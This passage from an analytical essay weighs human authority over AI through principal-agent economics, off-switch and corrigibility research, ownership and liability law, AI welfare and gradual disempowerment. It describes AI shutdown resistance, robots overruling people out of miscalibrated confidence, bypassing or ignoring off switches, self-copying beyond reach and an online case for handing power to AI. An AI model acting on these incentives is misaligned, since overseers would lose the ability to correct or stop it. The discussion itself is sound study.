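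Her right to decide is worth 9. If she becomes too busy to investigate more than one decision in twenty, the two results are 73.4 and 72.5, and her right is worth 0.9. She still has the authority but rarely has time to use it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons control shifts to subordinates, and an AI that produces proposals faster than anyone can read them causes both.

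They also argue that handing over formal authority makes a subordinate work harder, because he has more to gain from finding a good project if the boss can't overrule him. This mostly doesn't apply to an AI, which will read the logs whether or not the boss can overrule it.

A better AI can weaken the motivation of the people who work with it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a company with an AI and a human worker. The AI pursues the company's aims, but the worker's aims differ, like those of a lorry driver who would rather go through a friend's town for lunch. The AI doesn't always find the answer, so the company still needs the worker to look for one. But the better the AI gets, the less often his effort matters, so he may "fall asleep at the wheel".

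In one version of the model, the AI has the final say and finds the best project with probability E. The worker puts in enough effort to find a project with probability 1 − E. If the best project is worth 100 to the company and the worker's favourite is worth 90, the company's expected payoff is 100E + 90(1 − E)².

| How often the AI finds the answer | What the company expects |
|---|---|
| Never | 90.0 |
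| 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% | 83.6 |
| 90% | 90.9 |
| Always | 100.0 |

This company is worse off with an AI that finds the answer half the time than with no AI. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time to be worth having. Athey and colleagues conclude that it can make sense for a company to give the worker the final say, or to use a less reliable AI than it could get. In some cases the company may want an AI biased toward projects the worker dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them. But if an almost perfect AI is available, the company should let it make the decision.

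That last result is the strongest support this research gives premise 3, and it depends on an AI that has the company's aims. The model also isn't based on evidence about real workers. But it does account for the staff's aims diverging from the company's, which defenders of human control tend to forget when they discuss the AI's divergence. Suppose the shop has a deputy who forecasts demand perfectly but rents 0.2 too many servers because he hates late-night alarms. He costs the shop 0.040 a day, while an AI with a b of 0.1 would cost it 0.010. The shop should prefer the AI, even though the AI's aims also differ from its own.

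Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between keeping a decision and giving it away, in which the agent starts work without approval and the principal can stop it later at some cost. If stopping a half-finished rebuild costs the shop £2,000, the manager will accept any choice that is less than £2,000 worse than her own. Many people now supervise coding agents in roughly this way. The arrangement works only if the agent can't or won't prevent people from stopping it.

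### Why an AI might let people stop it

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell looked for a design without this problem. They model a robot that tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

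Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate ε, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

The robot does better by waiting as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. It benefits from the off switch because her decision to use it is evidence that the action was bad. A lightning strike that switched the robot off at random would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have reason to protect itself against one.

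The robot becomes less willing to wait as it becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so it should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. When gains and losses are equal, as they are here, the robot defers to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. It is applying premise 3 to its own case. An AI that accepted correction only for this reason would stop accepting it from most people once it was confident enough.

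Handing over a decision to a machine is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, and nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables its off switch, but if she makes mistakes, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

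Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. A robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants asks about things it should just do, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. If the robot could learn this some other way, it might do best to disable the off switch, gather that information, and then decide.

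### Disobeying because of a wrong model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders. It allows for mistakes by the person giving them and uses the orders to work out what she wants. They proved that, if its model of her is right, this robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better if she isn't perfectly rational. It has to disobey sometimes to gain this advantage. In simulations, it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

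This is a strong argument against blind obedience, and it gets stronger the more mistakes people make. But Milli and colleagues also tested a robot with a wrong model of what the person cares about. When the model included things that didn't matter to her, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did well. When the model left out things that did matter, the robot disobeyed too much and could do worse than one that followed every order.

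The repair agent could make the second mistake. Suppose it judges repairs by time and cost, and has no concept of a lost order. The engineer tells it to undo the update instead of rebuilding, because a rebuild would erase an hour of orders. Her instruction is a bad one by the agent's measures, so the agent concludes that she makes mistakes and gives her less weight each time she tries to protect the orders.

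Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often its model can explain each order on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

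*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a coding error leaves a robot with no reason to obey. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign in place of a minus, so the robot values the bad case at +54. This robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because by its own figures that action is better in both cases. Across all robots, a faulty one meets the bad case 5% of the time. This is an average loss of 2.5, more than the 2 that can be gained in the best case.

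Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. The faulty robot ignores the order to shut down because its calculations favor continuing. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey therefore recommends relying on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on getting every part of the robot's picture of human values right. The module still fails if the robot can find a way around the switch.

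His objection also applies to the rule about who errs more. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game estimates that it is right 95% of the time but is actually right 60% of the time, and the engineer errs 20% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting for her 7.5, so it overrules her. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting 4. The robot can't discover this by reasoning further with the same model. An AI's confidence is a reason to let it overrule people only if somebody has checked that confidence against something outside the model that produced it.

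### Making correction part of the design

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining or shutdown by those responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 with a list of requirements, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises. The AI should shut down when someone presses a button, and it should not prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it. Any new agents it builds should be corrigible too. Apart from this, it should pursue its goal as usual.

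These requirements are hard to meet together. Carey tried giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly. He also tried giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on. The robot is then indifferent to the button, but it will bypass the button for even a tiny gain.

More recent work claims some progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert an AI's goal into one that accepts updates. It says the converted goal meets all the requirements except the one about new agents, for which it offers an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) objects that ordinary training combines obedience and task performance into one score, so obedience isn't guaranteed to take priority when the two conflict. It proposes learning them separately, and proves that the resulting agent is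 corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the two sides have incomplete information. It also proves that small learning errors create only a limited chance of violating the safety requirements. Both results concern mathematical agents, so they apply to a real system only if it matches the definitions.

Researchers also still disagree about the definitions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule that an AI must not cause a shutdown request, since we might want an AI to encourage people to stop it if it sees that its own actions are leading to catastrophe. The paper also requires good shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances, which is easier to achieve but means someone has to specify those circumstances.

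*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI which treats its goal as settled will count a human veto as a loss, whatever the goal is. It accepts that the off-switch game describes an exception, and that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Its pessimistic conjecture holds only if that training fails to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Whether it carries over seems the right thing to argue about, because people can investigate it with real models.

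The legal article *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds a trade-off in the theorems on shutdown. The abilities to tell options apart and plan patiently make an agent useful, but they can also give it a stronger incentive to manipulate the shutdown button. The article concludes that regulators should also require safeguards that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as limits on what it can do before anyone needs to stop it. A cap on the number of servers is one such safeguard, provided that the AI can't change the cap.

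### Losses that nobody can undo

The server model averages the manager's losses over many days. If she rents too many servers on Tuesday, she can lower the cap on Wednesday. But a shop that loses its customers' trust, or the only copy of its records, may go out of business before it can correct the mistake.

A designer can model such a loss in the off-switch game by making the bad outcome worse. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action is worth +10, but there is a 5% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Acting at once is worth −40.5 on average, so the robot shouldn't do it. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 9.5 − 59.5ε, where ε is the person's error rate, so waiting is better than switching itself off if ε is below about 16%. The limit was 5% when the possible gain and loss were equal. An AI that understands the stakes therefore has more reason to defer when they are high, even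 to people who make more mistakes than it does.

If the AI's model values the disaster at −10, the AI will still use the 5% limit. It will then overrule an engineer who errs 10% of the time, even though acting is worth −40.5 and waiting for her is worth 3.55. With the servers, the manager would have seen an error like this in a month of bills and could have corrected it, but here the disaster may be the first sign of the error.

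## What owning an AI gives its owner

The manager in the server example could cap the AI's choices because the shop had put her in charge of its money. She had this right even though she forecast demand far worse than the AI did. People who regard AI as a tool often generalise from cases like hers and argue that people decide what AI does because they own it. But the shop only rents its AI, and different people can hold different parts of the set of rights that make up ownership.

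### Who holds which part

*Ownership and Possession* quotes the best-known list of what ownership involves, drawn up by the legal philosopher Tony Honoré. Owners may possess a thing, use it, manage it, take income from it, and dispose of it, including by selling or destroying it. They are protected against losing it, can pass it on, and hold it without a time limit. They must not use it harmfully, creditors can seize it for their debts, and any rights they have lent out eventually return to them.

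One person usually holds all of these rights over a bicycle. An AI agent involves at least three things that someone can have rights over. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, stored in a file. A running copy is the program at work on a computer. The service is what the shop rents. The table assumes that the shop has an ordinary subscription and that the developer keeps the weights private.

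| | Weights | Running copy | Rented service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The developer | The shop, through its engineer | The shop, within the developer's rules |
| Management | The developer decides on retraining and access | The shop sets its task and permissions | The shop decides which staff may use it |
| Income | The developer collects the fees | The shop keeps what the repair saves | The shop keeps its sales |
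| Sale | The developer can sell them | Nobody would buy one | The shop usually can't resell it |
| Destruction | The developer can delete them | The shop, the developer or the company that runs the computer can stop it | The shop can cancel, which leaves the model unchanged |
| Creditors' claims | A bankrupt developer's creditors can claim them | There is little to claim | The shop's creditors get an unexpired subscription at most |

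If the developer published the weights, the shop could run and retrain a copy on its own computers, and the developer would have no practical way to take that copy back.

Becker, in *Property Rights*, points out that people can own the same thing in different but overlapping senses because the rights that make up ownership can be held separately. Only the right to the capital, he says, seems able to define ownership by itself. By that test the developer owns the AI and the shop is more like a tenant. "Human ownership of AI" therefore means ownership by particular people, most of them shareholders in a few companies. Someone who says that people should stay in charge because they own AI is putting those shareholders and the directors they appoint in charge, and leaving everyone else with little or no say over the model.

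### Deciding what the contract leaves open

No list or contract covers everything that might happen. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on this in the 1980s and 1990. They treat owning an asset as having the residual right of control, the right to decide on any use of it that the law and the owner's contracts haven't settled.

When the shop's contract with the developer doesn't cover a decision, the company that owns the asset decides. The developer owns the model's weights, so if the contract doesn't set how long a version must be kept running, the developer may retire the one that the shop's staff have spent a year getting used to. If the agent proposes deleting the payment environment, the shop decides, because it owns the environment and the orders in it.

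Under this theory, the best owner is the one whose ownership leads to the largest total gain from investment. Suppose the shop could spend £30,000 fitting its records to one version of the model and earn an extra £50,000. If the developer owned the model, it could threaten to retire that version and demand half the £50,000. The shop would be left with £25,000, less than it spent, so it wouldn't invest. If the shop owned the model, it would keep the full £50,000 and gain £20,000 after costs. Suppose also that the developer could spend £60,000 on an improvement worth £100,000. It would invest if it owned the model, but if the shop did, the shop could bargain for half and leave the developer with only £50,000. The total gain is therefore £40,000 if the developer owns the model and £20,000 if the shop does, so the theory favours the developer.

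This calculation doesn't depend directly on who would make the better decision in situations the contract doesn't cover. An owner who doesn't know what to do can hire an expert or rent an AI, and still overrule either one. Skill matters indirectly, since someone who can get more out of an asset tends to pay more for it, but an AI that can't own anything can't offer to buy it.

The theory treats workers differently from machines because workers take their skills with them when they leave. A basketball club can trade a star's contract to another club, but it doesn't own him, and he can retire at any time. Courts generally won't force anyone to perform personal work. In 1852 an English court barred the singer Johanna Wagner from performing at a rival theatre, but it wouldn't order her to sing at the one she had signed with.

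An AI agent can't resign, and its skill stays in the weights, so the developer holds the bargaining power that a star player would have. This weakens the comparison with sport for both sides. A developer doesn't have to keep an AI happy the way a club has to keep a free player happy. But people who want to own a capable teammate can't cite the club as a precedent either, because clubs don't own their players.

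### The case for keeping AI as property

The best-known defence of owning AI is *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. She counts digital assistants as robots, and by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. People design, build and operate robots, and determine their goals at least indirectly. She thinks pretending otherwise does harm. A lonely person may give a machine the time and affection that another person could have returned, and an institution may blame the machine for what the institution did.

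Bryson's example is a railway station with no staff. It usually works well and may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station otherwise would. But when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages, but its passengers can now expect only what a machine can provide. Bryson wants every robot, including armed ones, to fall under the ordinary rule for tools, under which the operator is at fault for the damage unless the manufacturer built the tool badly.

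Her claim about control holds up less well today than her claim about responsibility. Developers now train systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict, so they determine those systems' goals only loosely. But a dog's owner can't fully predict the dog either, and still has to pay damages if it bites someone. The less predictable an agent is, the more its victims need someone who is responsible for the harm. On this view, people keep the final say over AI partly because they will have to pay for the harm it does, and an AI doesn't take on that liability by being right more often.

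### Who answers for an agent's acts

The law is mostly consistent with Bryson's view. Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused the discount and suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. From December 2026, European Union member states must apply revised product liability rules that cover software, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness.

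Nobody can sue the agent if it wipes out an hour of orders, but the customers can complain to the shop. The shop can try to recover its losses from the developer if the agent was faulty and the contract allows it.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as US states that had banned legal personhood for AI by September 2026. Tennessee's law, enacted in April, excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from its definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma told Public Radio Tulsa, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that he wanted to stop companies from shifting blame onto AI.

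These bans change little for now, because AI already had no legal rights. They also don't settle who is responsible when AI causes harm. A Missouri bill described in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) would hold the "owner or user" responsible, but in the shop's case those are two different companies. A related bill in the Missouri House of Representatives defines an end-user as someone who does not control the system, which makes it odd to hold the user responsible.

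AI Frontiers argues that the bans are premature. When an autonomous agent causes harm on its own, a victim may struggle to show that any person or company was at fault, and an AI with legal duties and its own money could at least pay. In 2017, the European Parliament similarly asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

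Critics, including Bryson, replied that people would use such robots to escape their own debts. A court can't jail a robot, and the robot's account may be empty when the victim sues. This has happened with other artificial persons, such as the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up with its own legal personality. The Council ran up large debts and couldn't pay them when the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued those states, but Britain's highest court found no rule that made them liable.

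A draft Delaware law raises the same worry because it would allow companies with an AI agent as manager and no directors or employees. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the draft awaits the state legislature's return in January 2027. Its backers explained in Fortune (2026) that each company would have a single member, a person or an organisation, who must keep it adequately funded. Beyond that, the member would owe the company's debts only after using it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law.

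Ordinary limited companies protect their owners too, but a human manager who commits fraud can go to prison. If an AI-run company with $100,000 in its account did $1 million of damage, its victims might recover a tenth of their losses, unless a court decided that the member should have put in more. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Delaware's secretary of state denies that the aim is to shield anyone and says the state wants to define who is liable. The draft would let an AI sign contracts and direct a business without having rights of its own. The AI's authority would come from the member who appointed it and the officials who admitted the company to the scheme.

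Courts have also refused to treat AI as an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light that he said his AI system DABUS had invented. A US appeals court ruled in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, that an inventor must be human. Thaler had argued in Britain that he should get the patents because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court rejected this argument, but said the outcome might have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. In 2025 another US appeals court denied him copyright in a picture because he named a machine as its only author. The right to income from an AI therefore doesn't automatically include patents and copyright in what it produces.

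### If the property has interests of its own

All these rules treat AI as a thing. If some AI systems have minds like ours and are moral patients, meaning their interests count morally for their own sake, then owning them resembles slavery. Legal title would not justify owning them, because slave owners also had legal title.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a person unless it differs from people in some relevant way. They don't think having silicon parts or a human designer is a relevant difference. They also argue that an AI's makers may owe it more than they would owe a human stranger, as parents do their children, because the makers are responsible for its existence and much of its character.

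Whether any AI has interests is uncertain. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that conscious or robustly agentic AI is a realistic possibility in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some inner experience within a decade. It criticizes state bans on AI personhood for including no date or procedure for reconsidering them.

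Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think that current systems are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because a model runs as many copies at once. It is hard to say what the moral patient would be. If each running copy has its own experiences, ending a session might harm someone, while selling the weights would not. If the weights are more like a person's lasting character, deleting them might be worse than ending a session.

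Being a moral patient doesn't always rule out having an owner. Most people accept that someone can own a dog, and laws against cruelty limit the owner's rights without ending them. Similar limits might be enough for an AI with the inner life of a dog. The comparison with slavery is strongest for an AI with something like a person's interest in running its own life.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to", meaning that nobody should make an AI to which people would have moral obligations. In her earlier paper, she asks builders to back up each robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that no one hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. She adds that a robot can't mind frustration unless somebody programs it to. Hoel and Aguirre similarly recommend that developers use designs with minimal capacity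 for consciousness.

This answers the objection only if builders know which designs to avoid. Developers don't program distress into a modern model or leave it out. They train the model and then study the result. The Regulatory Review describes research Anthropic published in April 2026, which found emotion-like representations influencing a model's behaviour. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Bryson's rule also gives an owner no guidance on what to do with an AI that somebody has already built in breach of it.

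### Freedom from an owner and power over others

An AI with a mind like a person's would have a strong claim not to be property, but premise 3 requires much more than that. When a country abolishes slavery, the people it frees can leave, keep their wages and refuse orders, but they don't gain a right to command their former owners. *The Rights Monster* separates persons' protections, such as freedom from torture, from their powers, such as voting. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) connects the passive side of legal personhood with having claims that others must respect and with having ultimate value. This passive side doesn't depend on capability. A newborn baby has the protections of a person many years before she can vote.

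The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI own property, make contracts and go to court, mainly to keep people safe. An AI with its own goals has little to lose by resisting a company that can delete it or take whatever it earns, and people who expect it to resist have a reason to attack first. An AI that could keep its pay and enforce its contracts would have something to lose, and both sides might gain more from years of trade than from a fight.

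That works only while the AI needs the courts. A system that could take what it wants has little use for a contract, as in Shapira's dispute with Israetel over trade. AI Frontiers adds that a powerful AI might use property rights to build up wealth at everyone else's expense. Hoel and Aguirre predict that giving AI almost any right will start a slide towards human disempowerment. Companies are a partial counterexample. They have owned property for centuries and almost nowhere been given a vote, though their money has bought them plenty of influence. The AI in this proposal would have only a trader's rights. It could turn down the shop's repair or charge double for it, but it couldn't give the engineer orders unless the shop hired it to.

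Full citizenship would be riskier, because developers can copy AI. In a country with 50 million human voters, 51 million copies of one model could win every election with one vote each. People could agree that an AI shouldn't be property and still have good reason to deny it the vote, or to give all its copies a single shared vote.

Some people in online discussions of AI would welcome a peaceful transfer of power to it. One version of their argument is that AI systems with their own goals deserve control over the future just as human children do, and that our discomfort comes from loyalty to our species. In this version, we are like 18th-century aristocrats, many of whom profited from the Industrial Revolution while their class lost its dominance. They might have delayed the change by resisting together, but individually they had better options.

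Children inherit the world because their parents grow old and die, not because they are more capable than their parents. Each child gets one vote on reaching adulthood, regardless of ability, and shares power with everyone else's children. Comparing AI to children therefore supports giving AI a share of the future, if it turns out to be a moral patient, alongside the human children who also expect one. It doesn't support giving control to whoever is most capable. A person can also object to losing her say over her own life, whatever species the new rulers belong to.

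The aristocrats are a less comforting example than they seem, because those who prospered relied on courts that kept protecting their land and money after their privileges shrank. Many French nobles lost both their privileges and their estates in the Revolution. People who gave up control to AI would need some assurance that it would keep respecting what they had left.

### Too few owners, or owners in name only

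Keeping AI as property could also concentrate power by making owners less dependent on other people. A company director today depends on staff who can argue, leak documents, strike or leave. If AI does their work, the skill belongs to whoever holds the model's weights, and an agent that obeys its owner in everything will carry out orders that a decent engineer would refuse. Similarly, a government that used obedient machines as soldiers would no longer be constrained by soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

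Lawmakers can limit this by dividing the owner's rights. They could tax a developer's income, require it to keep running a version that other businesses depend on, or give an outside body a say in what it does with the weights. Some lawmakers already require human oversight of certain systems. Each of these measures transfers some of the owner's authority to other people, so a critic of concentrated ownership does not need premise 3.

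Owners might also keep all their legal rights but be unable to do much with them. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines people serving ants. In one story, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but can't help when a disease starts killing the colonies. In another, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them beside the ants' nests. When the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can lead an infected ant away but can't use an antifungal. In the last story, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them travelling at close to the speed of light.

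Conitzer takes no position on whether such servants should be free. He argues that even if people could align a superintelligent AI, their concepts might be too limited to give it sensible instructions. On the economists' account, an owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The ants' instructions leave almost everything open, and the ants can't decide the rest because they don't know those questions exist. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, they would have authority without control, and they couldn't even understand the proposals. Conitzer allows that AI may never get that far ahead of us. If people could follow its explanations with a lot of effort and help, the right to decide would still be worth having.

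Legal ownership also needs enforcement. It is a claim against other people, who respect it partly because courts and police will act if they don't. If a rival firm stole the developer's weights, a judge could order its staff to delete them and punish anyone who refused. If an agent copied itself onto computers the developer couldn't reach, the developer would still own the weights, but a court order would help only if the agent obeyed it or somebody could find the computers and switch them off.

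## Whether people can stay in charge of more capable systems

Even if everyone agreed that people should have authority over AI, people might be unable to enforce their decisions. Researchers disagree about whether people can stay in charge partly because they start from different examples of more intelligent parties obeying less intelligent ones.

### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks it is very rare for a less capable being to control a more capable one. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 he could name only one example, a mother controlled by her baby. He expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing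 instincts* adds that he doesn't think people can keep such machines permanently subservient. He wants developers to make AI care about people as a mother cares about her child. He argues that most such AI systems would choose to keep this instinct because they wouldn't want us to die.

Hinton's example of a baby and her mother shows how a weaker party can be safe without being in charge. The baby can get her mother out of bed at night, but she doesn't decide where the family lives, and her mother will have her vaccinated even if she screams. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. His view is close to Israetel's idea of being guided by AI, although he reaches it out of fear, not out of hope as Israetel does.

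The example is also an incomplete model of safety. Mothers care for their babies partly because animals that neglected their young left fewer descendants. AI developers would have to produce the same care by training, and they can't easily distinguish an AI that cares from one that has learned to act as if it does. When a human mother neglects her child, relatives or the courts can step in, but nobody could step in if the AI in her role were the most powerful thing on Earth.

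Babies also grow up, and a good mother gradually lets them make their own decisions, but people might never catch up with an AI mother. Hinton has warned that a superintelligent AI could manage people the way an adult manages a three-year-old with sweets, and an affectionate AI might do that too.

### Leaders with cleverer staff

In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines, since political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are. He thinks people want to dominate each other because they evolved in social groups with hierarchies, and that engineers can give AI different drives.

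LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own, which he calls objective-driven AI. According to The Decoder, LeCun would build systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. He would add many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm around near people while holding a kitchen knife. Both men want to build good motives into AI, but LeCun thinks obedience can be one of them.

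LeCun is right that being clever is different from wanting power. But Hinton's subgoals don't require a wish to dominate, as Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot showed. LeCun's guardrails would have to restrain those subgoals, and "subservience to humans" is much harder to specify than the rule about the knife. For example, an engineer and her manager may give an AI opposite orders, so somebody has to decide in advance whose orders it should follow.

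LeCun's examples from human organisations are real, though. A committee at the Bank of England has set Britain's interest rates since 1997. Most of its members know far more about monetary policy than the chancellor of the exchequer, the minister who sets their inflation target. Chancellors have kept control of the target without much trouble, and that control doesn't depend on their being good at economics.

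| What keeps the committee answerable | Why it works on people | Whether it would work on an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Parliament can take the power back, and the Bank's staff would follow the law over the committee | Only through the people and companies that run the AI |
| Pay and reputation | Members want their salaries and their next jobs | Not on current systems, which own nothing |
| Rivals | Other economists would enjoy proving the committee wrong | Yes, if the rival systems have different faults and don't cooperate |
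| Dismissal | Someone else can do the job, and a former member can't set rates from home | Yes, as long as people can switch the AI off and manage without it |
| Dependence on colleagues | A member can do almost nothing alone | Less and less, as AI does more of the colleagues' work |

Rivals and dismissal are the most promising ways to stay in charge of AI, and both work fairly well today. The online shop can have another company's model check the agent's repair, or cancel its subscription to the agent. But greater capability could weaken both. The chancellor can replace a committee member because thousands of other people understand interest rates. If nobody at the shop understands the payment service any more, the shop might not be able to dismiss the agent without closing.

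The gap in ability also matters. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview that one reason people have been able to let others become powerful is that humans are roughly equal in intelligence. Even the mathematician John von Neumann, he noted, didn't take over the Earth. LeCun's leaders are therefore evidence that people can direct somewhat cleverer people within institutions that both sides need, but much weaker evidence that people could direct something more capable than a whole ministry.

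*What Success Might Look Like*, an online essay, gives a fictional example of how someone might stay in charge of more capable systems. Alice runs a company whose AI does research that she can't follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night preparing models and demonstrations to explain what matters for her decisions. AI systems from another company check his work, and Charlie, a human liaison officer, questions him before Alice wakes up. She judges the research by its effects on things she understands, much as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one.

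The essay assumes that researchers have already solved the technical problem of making AI follow instructions. It also concedes that Charlie could never catch an AI that was set on deceiving him, so other AI systems would have to do it. People mainly give feedback, which the developers have trained the AI to want. The arrangement is coherent, but it relies on the AI's motives almost as heavily as Hinton's proposal does. It also relies on people's motives, because the system would eventually fail if everyone in Alice's position stopped taking the job seriously.

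### Keeping the crown and losing the power

Rulers have sometimes lost power to the officials they relied on. In the seventh and eighth centuries, the Frankish kings left more and more of the government to their chief ministers, the mayors of the palace. According to the *Royal Frankish Annals*, one of these ministers, Pippin, sent envoys to ask the pope whether it was good for kings to have no power. The pope replied that it was better for the man who had the power to be called king. In 751 Pippin took the throne and sent the last king of the old line to a monastery.

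Other monarchs have lost their power while keeping the crown. The British monarch can still refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. Duvenaud warns that AI might similarly reduce people to figureheads of a machine economy they don't understand, like a king who starts out owning everything and ends up with little freedom to act. He thinks that would leave people very vulnerable.

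*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, gives the full argument that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever disobeyed. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. A company has to make things people want to buy, and it needs workers willing to make them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and people can spend mainly because they earn. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century.

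Governments also need people, because they are funded largely by taxes on people's work. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, unless he has obedient machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to their citizens.

This could happen even if nobody wants it. Companies may drop human review to keep up with competitors, and a government that prefers human officials may worry about falling behind a rival country that has automated its officials' work. Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising a "human in the loop" and voters to keep electing them for it. But he expects the policies never to take effect, because competition would make them too expensive.

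One remedy can also weaken another. If AI takes most people's jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. People could still buy things, but they would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on them for tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

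Losing control to AI could be pleasant for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but have less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI can use those resources more profitably. Duvenaud expects that at first services will improve and politicians who take advice from AI will represent voters better. The danger comes later, when resources run short and people no longer have anything to bargain with.

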